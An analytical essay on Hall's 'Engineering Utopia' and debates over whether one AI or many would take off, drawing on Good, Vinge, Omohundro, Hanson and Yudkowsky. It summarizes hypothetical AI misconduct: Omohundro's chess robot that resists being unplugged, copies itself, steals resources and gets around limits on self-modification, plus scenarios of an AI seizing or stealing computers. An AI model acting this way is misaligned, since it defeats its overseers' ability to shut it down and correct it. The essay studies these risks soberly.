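# J. Storrs Hall's "Engineering Utopia" (2008) and the case against a single-AI hard takeoff

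## Hard takeoff, and Hall's first objections in 2007

"Engineering Utopia" is an eight-page paper about how artificial intelligence might outgrow human ability and who would control it. J. Storrs Hall, an independent computer scientist, presented it in Memphis in March 2008, at a workshop that followed the first conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of a human mind. Some researchers feared at the time that one machine would learn to improve itself, outpace everyone else and take control. Hall thought this unlikely because an AI that worked only on itself would gain little compared with one that specialised and traded. He expected a community of AIs to grow together, and accepted that it could still leave humanity behind. He had published different objections in 2007, about hardware, software and the time it takes to learn.

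### Good, Vinge and the two kinds of takeoff

The fear of a hard takeoff starts from a 1965 argument by the British statistician I. J. Good. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century.

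Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, quoted Good's passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) and wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He expected "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control", perhaps set off by an experiment whose outcome astonished the experimenters. He thought a ban would only ensure that somebody else developed the technology first, because each advance in automation brings such a large economic and military advantage.

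By the time Hall wrote, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence had taken up the worry. Its best-known researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky, described "seed AI" in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) as an AI designed to understand and improve itself, and warned that the first AI to take off "had better be a Friendly AI". A machine rewriting its own code might remove whatever conscience its makers had put in, or leave it out of its successors. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) restated the concern in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, written for the same organisation under its later name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They warned that people might be unable to stop such an AI from pursuing goals that differ from their own. They wrote of a single AI for simplicity, but conceded in a footnote that several might take off at about the same time and compete for years or decades.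 They had no space to examine that case.

The terms "hard" and "soft" takeoff were in use by 1998. Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, a message that the economist Robin Hanson forwarded to a mailing list, divided the future into a hard takeoff, a soft takeoff and no singularity at all, and gave AI a "high possibility" of a hard takeoff. Authors have never agreed on how long each kind would last. In Yudkowsky's 2001 glossary, a hard takeoff lasts days or hours. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, suggested that a hard takeoff would take under 100 hours, without obvious warning signs, and that a soft takeoff would take years, with even its start and end open to debate. The LessWrong Wiki's *AI takeoff* gives a range of minutes to months for a hard takeoff and years to decades for a soft one.

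Hard and soft takeoffs are better distinguished by whether people have time to react than by any number of days. A hard takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level AI to overwhelming superiority too fast for society to respond to, and some authors would apply the term to a rise of a few years. A soft takeoff also reaches far beyond human ability, but slowly enough for people to notice and correct course. The number of AIs involved is a separate matter. In a single-AI takeoff, one AI or one project outgrows everyone else and takes control. In a collective takeoff, a community of trading AIs grows rapidly with none of them in command. Many writers conflate speed and number. For example, *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a later survey of the vocabulary, describes a hard takeoff as a single intelligence outstripping the world's ability to control it. Hall's 2007 objections mostly concern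 speed, while his 2008 paper mostly concerns the number of AIs.

### What stands in the way of a sudden takeoff

Hall took the idea of self-improving machines seriously. He had made his name in nanotechnology, where he originated the idea of "utility fog", a swarm of tiny robots that link up to form objects. His book *Beyond AI* (2007) was the first full-length non-fiction treatment of machine ethics, according to *J. Storrs Hall*, a profile in *Cosmos* magazine. *VARIAC* (Hall, 2008), which he also presented at the Memphis conference, describes his own experimental architecture, which was meant to learn by modifying and extending itself, including its ability to learn.

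Hall had not always been calm about the prospect. In *Is AI Near a Takeoff Point?*, Hall (2006) called runaway AI "quite possibly the first" of the big technological problems to hit, since it did not have to wait for advanced nanotechnology. A year later he argued that the runaway would be slow. In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, the twentieth chapter of *Beyond AI*, he uses three coined words for levels of AI: "diahuman" for machines within the human range, "epihuman" for those somewhat above it and "hyperhuman" for those far above it. In these terms, a hard takeoff is a jump to hyperhuman AI without a long stay at the lower levels.

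Hall begins with hardware. Nobody knew how much computing a mind needs, so he used three estimates of "human-equivalent processing power" (HEPP), each named after a researcher whose views it reflects. The figures appear in *HEPP*, a Foresight Institute post in which Hall reprinted the passage two years after the book.

| Estimate | Operations per second | Assumption | Hardware in 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
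| Minsky | 10^11 | The computers of the day are already adequate | A top-end PC |
| Moravec | 10^13.5 (about 30 trillion) | Better algorithms can replace much of what the brain does the hard way | A $30 million IBM Blue Gene, with some to spare |
| Kurzweil | 10^16 | The machine must simulate the firing of neurons | Nothing built or planned |

Hall's own best guess was Moravec's estimate, under which only the ten or so largest supercomputers in the world could run a diahuman AI. Their owners had bought them for other work, and someone who commandeered one would get the equivalent of a single ordinary person. An epihuman machine, let alone a hyperhuman one, would require a major construction project.

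This obstacle was bound to be temporary, and it shrank faster than Hall expected. He had forecast that $1,000 would buy a Moravec-scale machine around 2020. In the post he admits that he had not accounted for graphics chips, which already delivered a couple of trillion operations per second for roughly $500. Sixteen of them, at about $8,000, would have reached the Moravec level. In his 2006 essay, Hall had given the obstacle less weight. He argued that a good decision-maker is worth at least a million dollars to a corporation, and estimated that a million dollars already bought enough processing power for an AI with clever algorithms.

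The software for a hard takeoff was missing too. Such a takeoff needs an AI that can write better AI, and Hall considered automatic programming one of the most poorly developed parts of the field. He therefore expected the first human-level AIs to be "secretaries and truck drivers, not computer science researchers or even programmers". If machines learn to program late, society will have a long time to adapt while AI is useful and widespread but contributes nothing to its own improvement.

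Even if an AI computer scientist does arrive, Hall argued, it "will simply add one more scientist to the existing field", whose members are already trying to improve AI as fast as they can. He thought AIs would not noticeably accelerate progress until those working on the problem rivaled the whole human research community. Before that, he expected a more ordinary boost from the large amounts of money and talent that would enter the field once the public believed AI had made a breakthrough.

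The strength of this objection depends on how much it costs to run a copy of an AI. Unlike a human scientist, a program that does a scientist's work is a file, and Hall remarks later in the same chapter that AIs will reproduce simply by copying. "One more scientist" is about right while each copy needs its own supercomputer. Once a copy runs on cheap hardware, the first AI scientist can become thousands as quickly as its owner can buy machines. The objection therefore holds only as long as the hardware objection does, but Hall does not connect the two.

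Finally, Hall argues that intelligence takes time to develop. Humans have a supercomputer's worth of processing power in their heads, yet they need years to grow up and then about a decade to become expert in a field. Scientists need time to develop a theory, and engineers need more time to turn it into working systems. Early versions would be incomplete, buggy and slow. They would be slow because gains from better algorithms have roughly matched gains from better hardware, so the first programs in any area waste most of the computing they use. Hall estimates that mature AI software might run a human equivalent in real time on a machine that performs 10 trillion operations per second, but early software would not.

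The rest of the chapter also weakens part of this objection. Hall expects AIs to directly pass on what they have learned, so a new one could start with the experience of many predecessors. Only the first AI expert would then need the decade of apprenticeship. Copying would do less to reduce the time that theories, experiments and debugging take, so that half of the objection holds up better.

### Two exceptions

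Hall names two "wild-card possibilities" that could upset his reasoning. One is a rogue AI on a botnet, a network of hijacked home computers. He puts the processing power of the whole internet at 10,000 human equivalents by Moravec's estimate or 10 by Kurzweil's, and doubts that any botnet could gather even a fraction of one per cent of it at a time. Because the connections between the machines are slow, the useful estimate is closer to Kurzweil's, by which one per cent of the internet would equal a tenth of a human brain. The criminals, and later their AI, would also have to keep fighting security experts for control of the hijacked computers while they did the research. Hall expects AIs to run on botnets eventually, but he doesn't expect the first AI to appear there.

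The other exception is the possibility that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, was right about how little computing a mind needs. Almost every business and university already owned a machine at the Minsky level, so if a researcher found a simple, universal learning algorithm that could feed its gains back into itself, hardware would not limit it. Hall explains the intuition by noting that people build flying machines with far fewer moving parts than a bird. He thought Minsky "closer to being right than is generally recognized", but guessed that any adaptable mind would still have to do a great deal of computationally intensive trial-and-error search, which would slow every AI capable of runaway feedback. He presents this as his own intuition and gives no evidence for it, so the case against a hard takeoff depends at this point on a guess about an undiscovered algorithm.

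### The forecasts of 2007

The chapter contains several predictions definite enough to check:

- The first human-level AIs will do jobs like those of secretaries and truck drivers, and programming and computer science will come later.
- The first acceleration of AI research will come from new funding and human talent. AI's own contribution will become perceptible only when its total effort begins to rival that of the human research community.
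- Once the first "genuinely general" AIs able to extend themselves appear (Hall calls such machines "autogenous"), a full decade will most likely pass before they are "significantly more capable" than people.
- In that period "no one person, group, or even school of thought will control" the process.

The decade is Hall's central forecast and the hardest to score, because he sets no test for "genuinely general" or "significantly more capable". The earlier someone dates the first general AI, the easier the prediction is to satisfy.

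The forecast about control has weaker support than the one about speed. A slow takeoff makes a single winner less likely because it gives rivals time to catch up, but a project with a steady lead could still widen it over ten years instead of ten days. Hall comes close to admitting this a few paragraphs later, when he writes that differences in ability among AIs could be much larger than those among people, and more closely tied to an early "edge" in the race for resources.

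### Can a machine improve itself without limit?

Chapter 20 assumes that self-improvement can continue indefinitely once it starts. In *Self-improving AI*, an article in *Minds and Machines*, Hall (2007) asks whether it can. Many AI researchers thought it could not and spoke of the "bootstrap fallacy", because every program built to improve itself had stalled at a disappointingly low level. The famous cases were Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko, which made discoveries by applying and altering rules of thumb. Both worked well for a while and then stalled. They lacked what Hall calls "universality", a level of ability at which a learner can keep improving itself without limit.

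He takes the case against universality seriously. Chimpanzees learn, but they will never build a chimpanzee-level AI, and human intelligence does not show runaway growth either. There is also a theoretical worry that a system learns quickly only if it has a strong inductive bias, a built-in leaning towards some kinds of explanation, and that the stronger the bias, the fewer things it can learn.

The history of science persuades Hall that universality is possible. Individual scientists forget, grow old and become set in their ways, but the scientific community keeps overturning its own assumptions and shows no sign of a limit to what it can learn. Different people have different biases, and sooner or later someone's bias fits the part of the world under study. He suggests that the average human mind may fall just short of universality, since a research scientist needs an IQ of about 140.

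This gives him a new reason to expect a slow takeoff, in addition to the hardware and software objections, which the article repeats. He argues that self-improvement has unlimited scope only once AIs have advanced from ordinary human ability to that of a research scientist and there are enough of them to form a community. The first human-level machine would therefore be a long way from an intelligence explosion.

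The inference is weaker than it looks, because even if a community of scientists can improve without limit, something smaller might be able to as well. Hall himself wonders whether a speeded-up AI with an IQ of 140 or 200 might manage an exponential takeoff on its own. He projects from Moore's law that the same human-level software would run 1,000 times faster ten years later for the same money, and would do a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks. He also says that anyone able to build a human-level machine could build one that emulates the scientific community. One company could own that emulated community and run it in its data centre, and its rise would then differ from a single-AI takeoff only in the number of programs. In his 2007 writings, Hall says little against that possibility beyond a short passage in *Beyond AI* on why AIs and people would both gain from trade.

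## The argument of "Engineering Utopia": an AI gains more by trading than by working on itself alone

"Engineering Utopia" takes up a question that Hall's 2007 writings mostly did not address: why we should not expect one AI, or one project, to outpace all the others. The paper is on pages 460 to 467 of the AGI-08 conference proceedings, which IOS Press published in 2008. The bibliography dblp lists it among the workshop papers, alongside Stephen Omohundro's "The Basic AI Drives". The organizers wanted the workshop to discuss the social, ethical and futurological implications of AGI in light of the conference's technical work.

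Hall republished the core of his analysis in February 2009 as the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3*, noting that it came from a paper he had given at AGI-08. Tim Tyler critiques the paper in *How Quickly Will Machine Intelligence Take Off?* and quotes two of the same passages almost word for word.

### Why a better producer still trades

Hall's argument applies the law of comparative advantage, which holds that two parties can both gain by specialising and trading even if one of them is better at everything. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, a forum post, illustrates it with hamburgers and cat videos. A person needs 10,000 joules to make either one. An AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video, so it is far more efficient at both. But the AI could make four hamburgers with the energy it uses for one video, while the person could make only one. If the person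 makes a video and swaps it for two hamburgers, the person spends 10,000 joules instead of the 20,000 needed to make the hamburgers. The AI spends 10 joules making the hamburgers instead of 20 making the video.

Any price between one and four hamburgers leaves both sides better off. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* points out that the law of comparative advantage does not determine how the two sides divide the gains. At a price just above one hamburger, nearly all the gain goes to the AI.

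Hall uses this reasoning against the idea that a very intelligent machine would improve rapidly by redesigning its own hardware. An AI that isn't a hardware expert should do whatever it does best, perhaps software, and buy its hardware, while one that is should sell its designs and buy its software. Either way, it gets better equipment than it could build alone, and pays for it from the same limited budget as any other improvement.

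### The accountant's arithmetic

As in his 2007 article, Hall starts from human intelligence. He argues that one person hardly looks self-improving, but a culture that invents writing, printing and the scientific method clearly is. He then asks how much a single AI could improve by its own efforts. The answer depends on the share of its resources it can devote to improving itself and how much it gains from doing so.

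Hall assumes that the share is 10 per cent. An AI in the general economy has to pay for power, space, communications and capital like any other business, so it cannot reinvest more than its profit margin. Ten per cent is generous compared with the share of people who do similar work. By Hall's estimate, about 1 per cent of Americans are scientists or engineers, and about 1 per cent of those work in fields related to cognitive science. That makes 30,000 people, or one in 10,000. If a laboratory paid its bills, an AI could spend all its time on itself, but Hall notes that AI laboratories have few resources to give it.

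To estimate the return, Hall assumes that the AI is as productive as one human researcher. He rejects the objection that a program would be unusually good at rewriting programs, because programmers quickly turn advances in software technique into tools that human programmers can use too, and because the hardest part of the work, designing a system at a high level, takes the full range of mental abilities. He therefore expects an AI's programming ability to roughly match its general competence. He suspects that many stories of an overnight takeoff are circular, because they seem to assume hyperhuman ability at the start. JamesG, a reader who commented on the Foresight Institute reprint, replied that computers already have enormous advantages in arithmetic and memory, so an AI with a human's computing power need not be limited to a human's output. Hall's assumption fails if an AI can be much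 better at AI research than at everything else.

Hall supposes that the 30,000 researchers collectively improve their models of intelligence at the rate of Moore's law, the exponential growth in computing power for a given price. He divides that rate by 30,000 and gets 0.00002 per researcher per year, which implies about 60 per cent a year for the whole field. An AI doing one researcher's work on itself full time would improve by 0.002 per cent a year and take about 35,000 years to double its ability. At Hall's 10 per cent rather than full time, it would take ten times as long. The hardware on the market improves by about 60 per cent a year, so Hall concludes that the AI would do far better to take a job, say in accountancy, and spend its salary on upgrades.

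An AI that kept upgrading in this way, at 60 per cent a year, would match the work of 30,000 researchers after about 22 years. It would then be large enough to do without the market if the rest of the field stood still, but Hall argues that the break-even point moves. Once a human-level AI costs less than a human worker, other employers will use such AIs too. The cost of that labour then falls with the price of computing, and the number of minds working on computing and cognitive science rises as fast as the AI's own power. After 22 years the field has also grown 30,000-fold. Hall compares this to buying chips: "You may improve your chip-building ability — but so will Intel".

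Hall concludes that an AI working on itself alone will fall further and further behind the technology on the market. He calls this result "very robust" because it holds even if the AI spends everything on itself and 300 researchers are enough to sustain Moore's law. The arithmetic supports this, since under those assumptions the AI would improve by 0.2 per cent a year, 300 times slower than the market.

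### What copying changes

Hall's result is robust only for an AI that does the work of one researcher. Under the assumptions most favourable to the AI, 300 copies would match the whole field. Copying weakens the claim in *Beyond AI* about "one more scientist", as Tyler points out. It weakens the 2008 argument even more, because that argument depends on the ratio between one AI and everyone else.

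Suppose, using invented numbers, that the research field does 1,000 units of improvement work a year and sells the results as products, while one AI can do 10 units. If the AI works alone, it advances by 10. If it takes a job and buys the products, it gets the benefit of all 1,000, a hundred times as much, because the field spreads its costs over many customers.

Now suppose that its owner makes 200 copies. Together they do 2,000 units a year, more than the field does, without buying anything. They can still gain by trading. If 20 copies earn the money to buy the field's products while 180 do research, the group can advance by as much as 2,800 units a year, provided that its research does not duplicate the field's.

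| Arrangement (illustrative) | Improvement in one year |
|---|---|
| One AI, working alone | 10 |
| One AI, buying the field's products | 1,000 |
| 200 copies, working alone | 2,000 |
| 180 copies on research, 20 earning money for the field's products | Up to 2,800 |
| The rest of the field, without the copies' results | 1,000 |

Comparative advantage therefore supports Hall's advice that an AI should trade, whatever its size. His prediction that an AI working alone will fall behind is a separate claim, and it is true only while that AI is small compared with the field. An AI can gain from trade and still be on its way to dominance.

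Hall's moving break-even point is the best reply to this. If anyone can hire the same AI, competitors will make copies too. If the field also grew 200-fold, it would do 200,000 units of work against the copies' 2,000, restoring the original ratio. But this works only if human-level AI is on sale to everyone at a competitive price. If one owner has the only good version and keeps the copies for its own research, the field has nothing comparable to hire.

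### A community that outgrows humanity

Hall still thinks progress could be fast. In his "fanciful example", the 30,000 researchers build an AI that can do their work, make 30,000 copies of it and resign. The money for their salaries now rents commercial servers for the copies. At first the AIs accomplish exactly what the humans did. As computing gets cheaper, the same money pays for more of them, and their research also makes their own software more efficient. A few studies had found that software improves at very roughly the same rate as hardware, so Hall doubles the Moore's law rate. He estimates that the community would grow from 30,000 human equivalents to about 5 billion in a decade.

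The figure of 5 billion depends heavily on his starting rate, which implies that computing power per dollar doubles about every 14 months. With the more usual 18 months, the same calculation gives about 310 million. Either community would be far larger than any human research profession has ever been.

This is the collective takeoff, which Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey of the field, *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015), also presents as Hall's conclusion.

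Hall presents his growth rate as an upper bound. He argues that most technologies follow an S-curve and level off, and that the slowest-improving component holds back the rest. Memory, disks and communications, for example, improve at different rates. He also does not expect a whole profession to hand over its salaries.

The bound is less secure than these reasons suggest. When Hall calculates what a lone AI can do, he makes progress proportional to the number of researchers. But in the example of the 30,000 copies, the number of researchers grows more than 100,000-fold while the growth rate stays the same. If each human equivalent kept adding 0.00002 a year, growth would accelerate without limit and become infinite, on paper, in about 20 months. To avoid this obviously unrealistic result, Hall has to assume that further progress gets harder about as fast as the workforce grows. This may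 be true, but he does not argue for it, and whether growth takes a decade or comes as a sudden jump depends on it. Yudkowsky commented on the reprint that this kind of feedback was a common sticking point, and that he and Robin Hanson had already debated it at great length.

Even at Hall's pace, people might not have long to react. His rate gives about 1 million human equivalents after three years and 12 million after five. Sotala and Yampolskiy would call it a hard takeoff if AI gained effective control of the world within "a few years or less". They also doubt that many AIs are safer than one, because competition could favour the AIs least burdened with goals such as respect for human values. If Hall is right, a single AI ruler is less likely, but his argument gives no reason to think people would control the community of AIs that replaces it.

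### Large budgets, suppliers and secrets

Tyler agrees with the spirit of Hall's conclusions but finds many of the arguments unconvincing. He disputes the claim that an AI will progress slowly if it spends only a small share of its income on self-improvement, because a superintelligent agent might earn so much that even a small fraction would be an enormous research budget. Sotala and Yampolskiy add that an AI could save its money and spend it all at once on rented computers, which would briefly give it far more computing power than its usual budget could buy.

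Hall could answer that a budget is large or small only in comparison with everyone else's. Anyone who claims that an AI starting on one accountant's salary will have enormous revenue has to explain where the revenue comes from, and the argument is circular if the explanation is that the AI was already superintelligent. This answer works against a lone machine that starts from nothing, but less well against an existing company, which is the kind of starting point Tyler expects. He describes Google as a system of people and machines that had been improving itself since the 1990s. A company like that begins with revenue, staff and data centres, so Hall's ratio of 30,000 to one does not apply to it.

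Tyler also questions whether an AI would always be better off buying its chips. He expects a superintelligent agent to start as a customer and to offer Intel a technology-sharing deal if it had something to contribute. But if competition regulators blocked the deal, the agent might tire of Intel's slow progress, develop its own chips and overtake the company despite its head start. Hall could reply that Intel would be hiring AIs too, so the agent would have to outdo Intel and all the AIs it could afford. That is a good reply as long as the AIs for hire are about as capable as the agent. Hall's "always" also depends on a supplier being willing to sell at a reasonable price. If the supplier refuses, overcharges or runs out of capacity, it can make sense for an AI to make its own chips, even if it is less efficient at it.

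Secrecy is a harder problem for Hall. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* extends a model from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* to AIs that divide their effort between improving themselves and trading. If the leading projects keep their algorithms secret, the top project could gain a substantial lead in intelligence over its nearest rival. If it then puts most of its effort into private improvements, the result begins to look like the runaway Hall rejects.

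Trade does not prevent this and may even help it happen. Hall's accountant sells accounting and buys hardware, so it never has to sell the algorithms that make it a good accountant. A secretive project could likewise buy everything the market offers while its rivals get nothing from its research. Hall could reply that secrets leak, that others make the same discoveries, and that any one project's private work is small compared with the whole market's. The last point is the same assumption about size as before.

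### Partners who can be replaced

Other writers have used comparative advantage to argue that powerful AIs would rather trade with people than harm them. Sotala and Yampolskiy object that this assumes the AI lacks the will or the opportunity to eliminate its human partners and trade with better ones. Even without violence, technological progress can push wages below what a worker needs to survive. They cite the economic historian Gregory Clark's example of Britain's working horses, which numbered 3.25 million in 1901 and fewer than 2 million by 1924, after the internal combustion engine had taken over much of their work. Clark observes that there was always some wage at which all the horses could have kept their jobs, but it would not have paid for their feed.

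Hall could answer that his calculation concerns what an AI should do to improve fastest, and doesn't rely on trade to protect people. It holds whether the AI's partners are humans or other machines. He could add that if an AI destroyed its partners, the rest of the community would have a reason to stop dealing with it. That deterrent protects people only if the other AIs care what happens to people or fear that they themselves will be next.

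Hall relies on the morality of AIs, rather than on economics, to keep humans safe. In *Beyond AI* he argues that people have become morally better as they have become smarter, and he expects AIs to develop a "hyperhuman morality" in the same way. If he is wrong, AIs could specialise and trade as he advises and still have no use for humans as partners.

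## Hanson and Yudkowsky on the same question, 2008 to 2013

At the Memphis workshop where Hall presented "Engineering Utopia", the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave a ten-minute talk that seems to support the opposite conclusion. In the paper behind the talk, *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that are present unless the designers explicitly counteract them. The drives to improve oneself and to acquire resources bear on Hall's argument.

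A system that learns faster or runs better algorithms will do better at its goal for the rest of its existence, so almost any goal gives it a reason to improve itself. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, a transcript, illustrates this with a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It would resist being unplugged, because it couldn't play chess while switched off. It would also break into other machines, copy itself and steal resources. Its makers could lock it out of its own code or give it an aversion to changing itself, but Omohundro expected a capable system to work around such barriers, perhaps by building another agent to do what it could not.

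Hall's account of the cheapest way for an AI to improve itself is compatible with Omohundro's claim that it will want to. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to become more like the rational agents of economic theory, because inconsistent preferences waste resources. A rational agent buys an upgrade whenever that costs less than making one, so Hall's accountant, which spends its salary on hardware, is acting on the drive to self-improve that Omohundro describes.

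Omohundro and Hall conflict over resources. Omohundro's chess robot has no reason to care whom it hurts, so it will steal computing power if stealing is cheaper than renting. Hall mentions theft only briefly, to say that an AI on stolen machines could probably not devote more than 10 per cent of its resources to basic research. That limits how fast a thief would progress, but trade is still the better policy only if somebody makes theft expensive.

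Omohundro's reasoning also raises a problem with buying software. He expects an AI to guard its goals, since a version of itself with different goals would work against its present ones. In one of his examples, a book-loving agent starts burning books after a suggestion from a malicious arsonist. An AI that installs another party's improvements to its own reasoning runs a similar risk, so it may prefer to write the software itself, even if the result is worse. Hall doesn't account for this risk when he compares making software with buying it.

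### UberTool and Douglas Engelbart

In November 2008, eight months after the workshop, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky began a long debate on the blog Overcoming Bias about whether an AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, or "go foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. The two also debated in person at Jane Street Capital in June 2011, and Hanson returned to the subject in 2014 (Alignment Forum, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*).

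Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. Companies use tools to improve other tools, and sometimes tool A helps to improve B, B helps to improve C, and C helps to improve A. These bursts of improvement usually end quickly. By Hanson's count, no more than three in human history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. UberTool believes it has found a set of tools that could start another. It will sell a few minor patents but keep its main improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

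UberTool is a human version of the AI that Hall thought would fall behind. Hanson tested the idea on a real project rather than calculating growth rates. In 1962 Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build a set of tools that would rapidly improve one another, and then led a skilled team that worked on the plan for years. In 1968 he demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. Hanson thought it hard to imagine better conditions for a takeoff. Yet the tools did not make the team radically productive, even at improving the tools, and in the early 1970s Engelbart lost most of his funding and his team dispersed.

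Hanson doubted that a few missing insights were to blame. He thought that travelling forward in time to see a demonstration of modern software would not have helped Engelbart much. Most tools also need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. If AI is like this, a project that isolates itself will miss most of them.

The Engelbart case is good evidence about tools that help people think, but weaker evidence about machines that do the thinking. A mouse and a text editor help people write and share ideas faster, but Engelbart's engineers still had to come up with the next improvement themselves. An AI that does research could speed up that step too, but it would still need the thousands of small insights, many of which come from watching what goes wrong when other people use a product.

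Hanson then listed the factors that determine how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the rest. The gap widens if earlier wins make later ones easier, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices rather than many small ones. It narrows if information leaks, if competitors share standards or own parts of one another, or if firms need inputs from each other, since "winner gains are also supplier gains". That last factor is close to Hall's argument. Hanson conceded that some past innovations had a single winner, such as the form of life now on Earth, which seems to have eliminated every trace of any other. He thought farming and industry spread their gains more widely mainly because information leaked more easily.

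One of Hall's own expectations counts against him by the same list. In *Singularity, part 4*, published by the Foresight Institute in early 2009, he guessed that researchers would find the "secret trick" of AI, the way to make a mind extend itself, within a decade. If AI depends on one trick, whoever finds it could get far ahead of everyone else until it leaks. But Hall also expected cheaper computers to let many more people experiment, which would make it likely that someone else would find the trick soon after.

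### A mind that rewrites itself

Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's factors and added several of his own. He put most weight on "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its further work. He thought this helped explain why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Hanson answered that he was not sure he understood the term and did not see why AIs would build on earlier wins any more than human teams of toolmakers do.

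Yudkowsky (2013) gave a fuller explanation in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He pointed out that people have invented farming, science and computers without ever using these advances to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or improve the brain's basic algorithms. UberTool's engineers get better tools but keep the same brains. An AI could improve the part of itself that does the inventing, so he expected its growth to be far steeper than anything in human history.

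During the debate, Yudkowsky said, "The future contains a feedback loop that the past does not." A reader of Overcoming Bias objected that such loops are old. Brains have influenced the next generation of brains through people's choice of mates, culture builds on itself, and people have used computers to design better computers for decades. The objection is right that such loops are old, but these examples take years or generations and involve many people. A single-AI takeoff needs a fast loop that one project can keep to itself, whether or not the loop is new.

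The two men also disagreed about whether AI projects would share their improvements. Yudkowsky argued that competitors share more when they have similar values and when coming second still brings a reasonable reward. Engelbart could show the mouse to fellow scientists because nobody's future depended on having it first. People whose projects have different goals for a superintelligent machine, and who believe that the first to build one wins everything, have much less reason to cooperate. Yudkowsky added that many people can use the same design, but they can't share computing power in the same way. An AI that seized all the poorly defended computers on the internet might then defend them against other AIs.

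Yudkowsky's argument gives more reason to doubt that AIs will share designs than that they will trade, since even bitter rivals sell each other services and finished products. But Hanson's forecast relies on knowledge spreading as well as goods, so secrecy would weaken it as it weakens Hall's.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In 2013 Yudkowsky tried to reduce the dispute to a quantity that researchers could estimate. He called it the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more an AI improves when it uses its improved thinking to work on itself. He illustrated this with the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, which physicists started in Chicago in 1942. When a neutron splits an atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which can split other atoms. The reaction grows if each neutron leads on average to more than one new neutron, and dies away if it leads to fewer than one.

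The same arithmetic applies to improvements. Suppose an AI makes one unit of improvement, and each unit leads to either 0.5 or 1.1 units in the next round.

| Round | New improvement at 0.5 | Total at 0.5 | New improvement at 1.1 | Total at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.75 | 1.21 | 3.31 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 1.875 | 1.331 | 4.641 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 1.998 | 2.358 | 15.937 |

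At a return of 0.5, the total approaches 2 but never passes it. At 1.1, each round is larger than the last, and the total grows without limit if the return stays there.

The speed of growth depends on both the return and the time each round takes. In the Chicago pile, each neutron led to 1.0006 others, and the reaction doubled every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons emerged late. Yudkowsky notes that with the same return from prompt neutrons alone, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. If an AI has a return of 1.1, the improvement it makes per round doubles in a little over seven rounds, which is about a week if a round takes a day and about seven years if each round has to wait a year for new chips.

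Yudkowsky describes three possible outcomes:

- **Fizzle (a return below one).** Each further gain in ability takes exponentially more computing. If 1,000 units of thinking yield only their natural logarithm, the AI gets back 6.908 units, and reinvesting those raises the yield to just 6.915.
- **Combustion (slightly above one).** AI gradually speeds up the growth of the whole economy, and no single AI contributes more than a tiny part of the progress. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, while noting that Hanson had not confirmed it.
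- **Explosion (far above one, with short rounds).** One AI rewrites its software, or buys or steals far more hardware, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. It is soon able to design its own molecular machinery.

Yudkowsky's main evidence that AI self-improvement would not fizzle out comes from human evolution. Evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains did not become drastically harder to produce. He calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". It suggests that the next improvement to a mind need not be far harder than the last, but it doesn't show how much an AI could improve itself with a given amount of work, which he presents as an open problem.

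Hall's growth estimate depends on the same unknown, but he also asks who receives the return. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each unit of improvement leads to 1.1 further units, of which 0.1 arise inside the AI that made it and 1.0 among the customers who buy the improved product and build on it. An AI cut off from the market would stall at a total of about 1.11 units from one initial unit. The runaway growth would occur in the wider economy, and the AI could share in it by buying other firms' products.

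The conclusion reverses if all 1.1 units arise inside the AI, because it can then keep growing without selling anything, and trade only speeds up its growth. A collective takeoff can draw on the return across all projects, but a single-AI takeoff depends on the return inside one. Hall's ratio of one AI to 30,000 researchers makes that inside return tiny, but copying the AI raises it.

Yudkowsky's framework allows for a takeoff by one AI or by many, since he asks both whether a single AI could reach a return above one and whether "a global population of AIs" could. Even in his explosion scenario, the AI starts by relying on outside suppliers. It may buy server time, and it emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which deliver within 72 hours. It stops depending on suppliers only after it has used their products to build something better. Hall's claim that an AI will always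 do better to buy depends on suppliers improving as fast as their customer, and in Yudkowsky's scenario they have only days to do so.

### Where Hall stood

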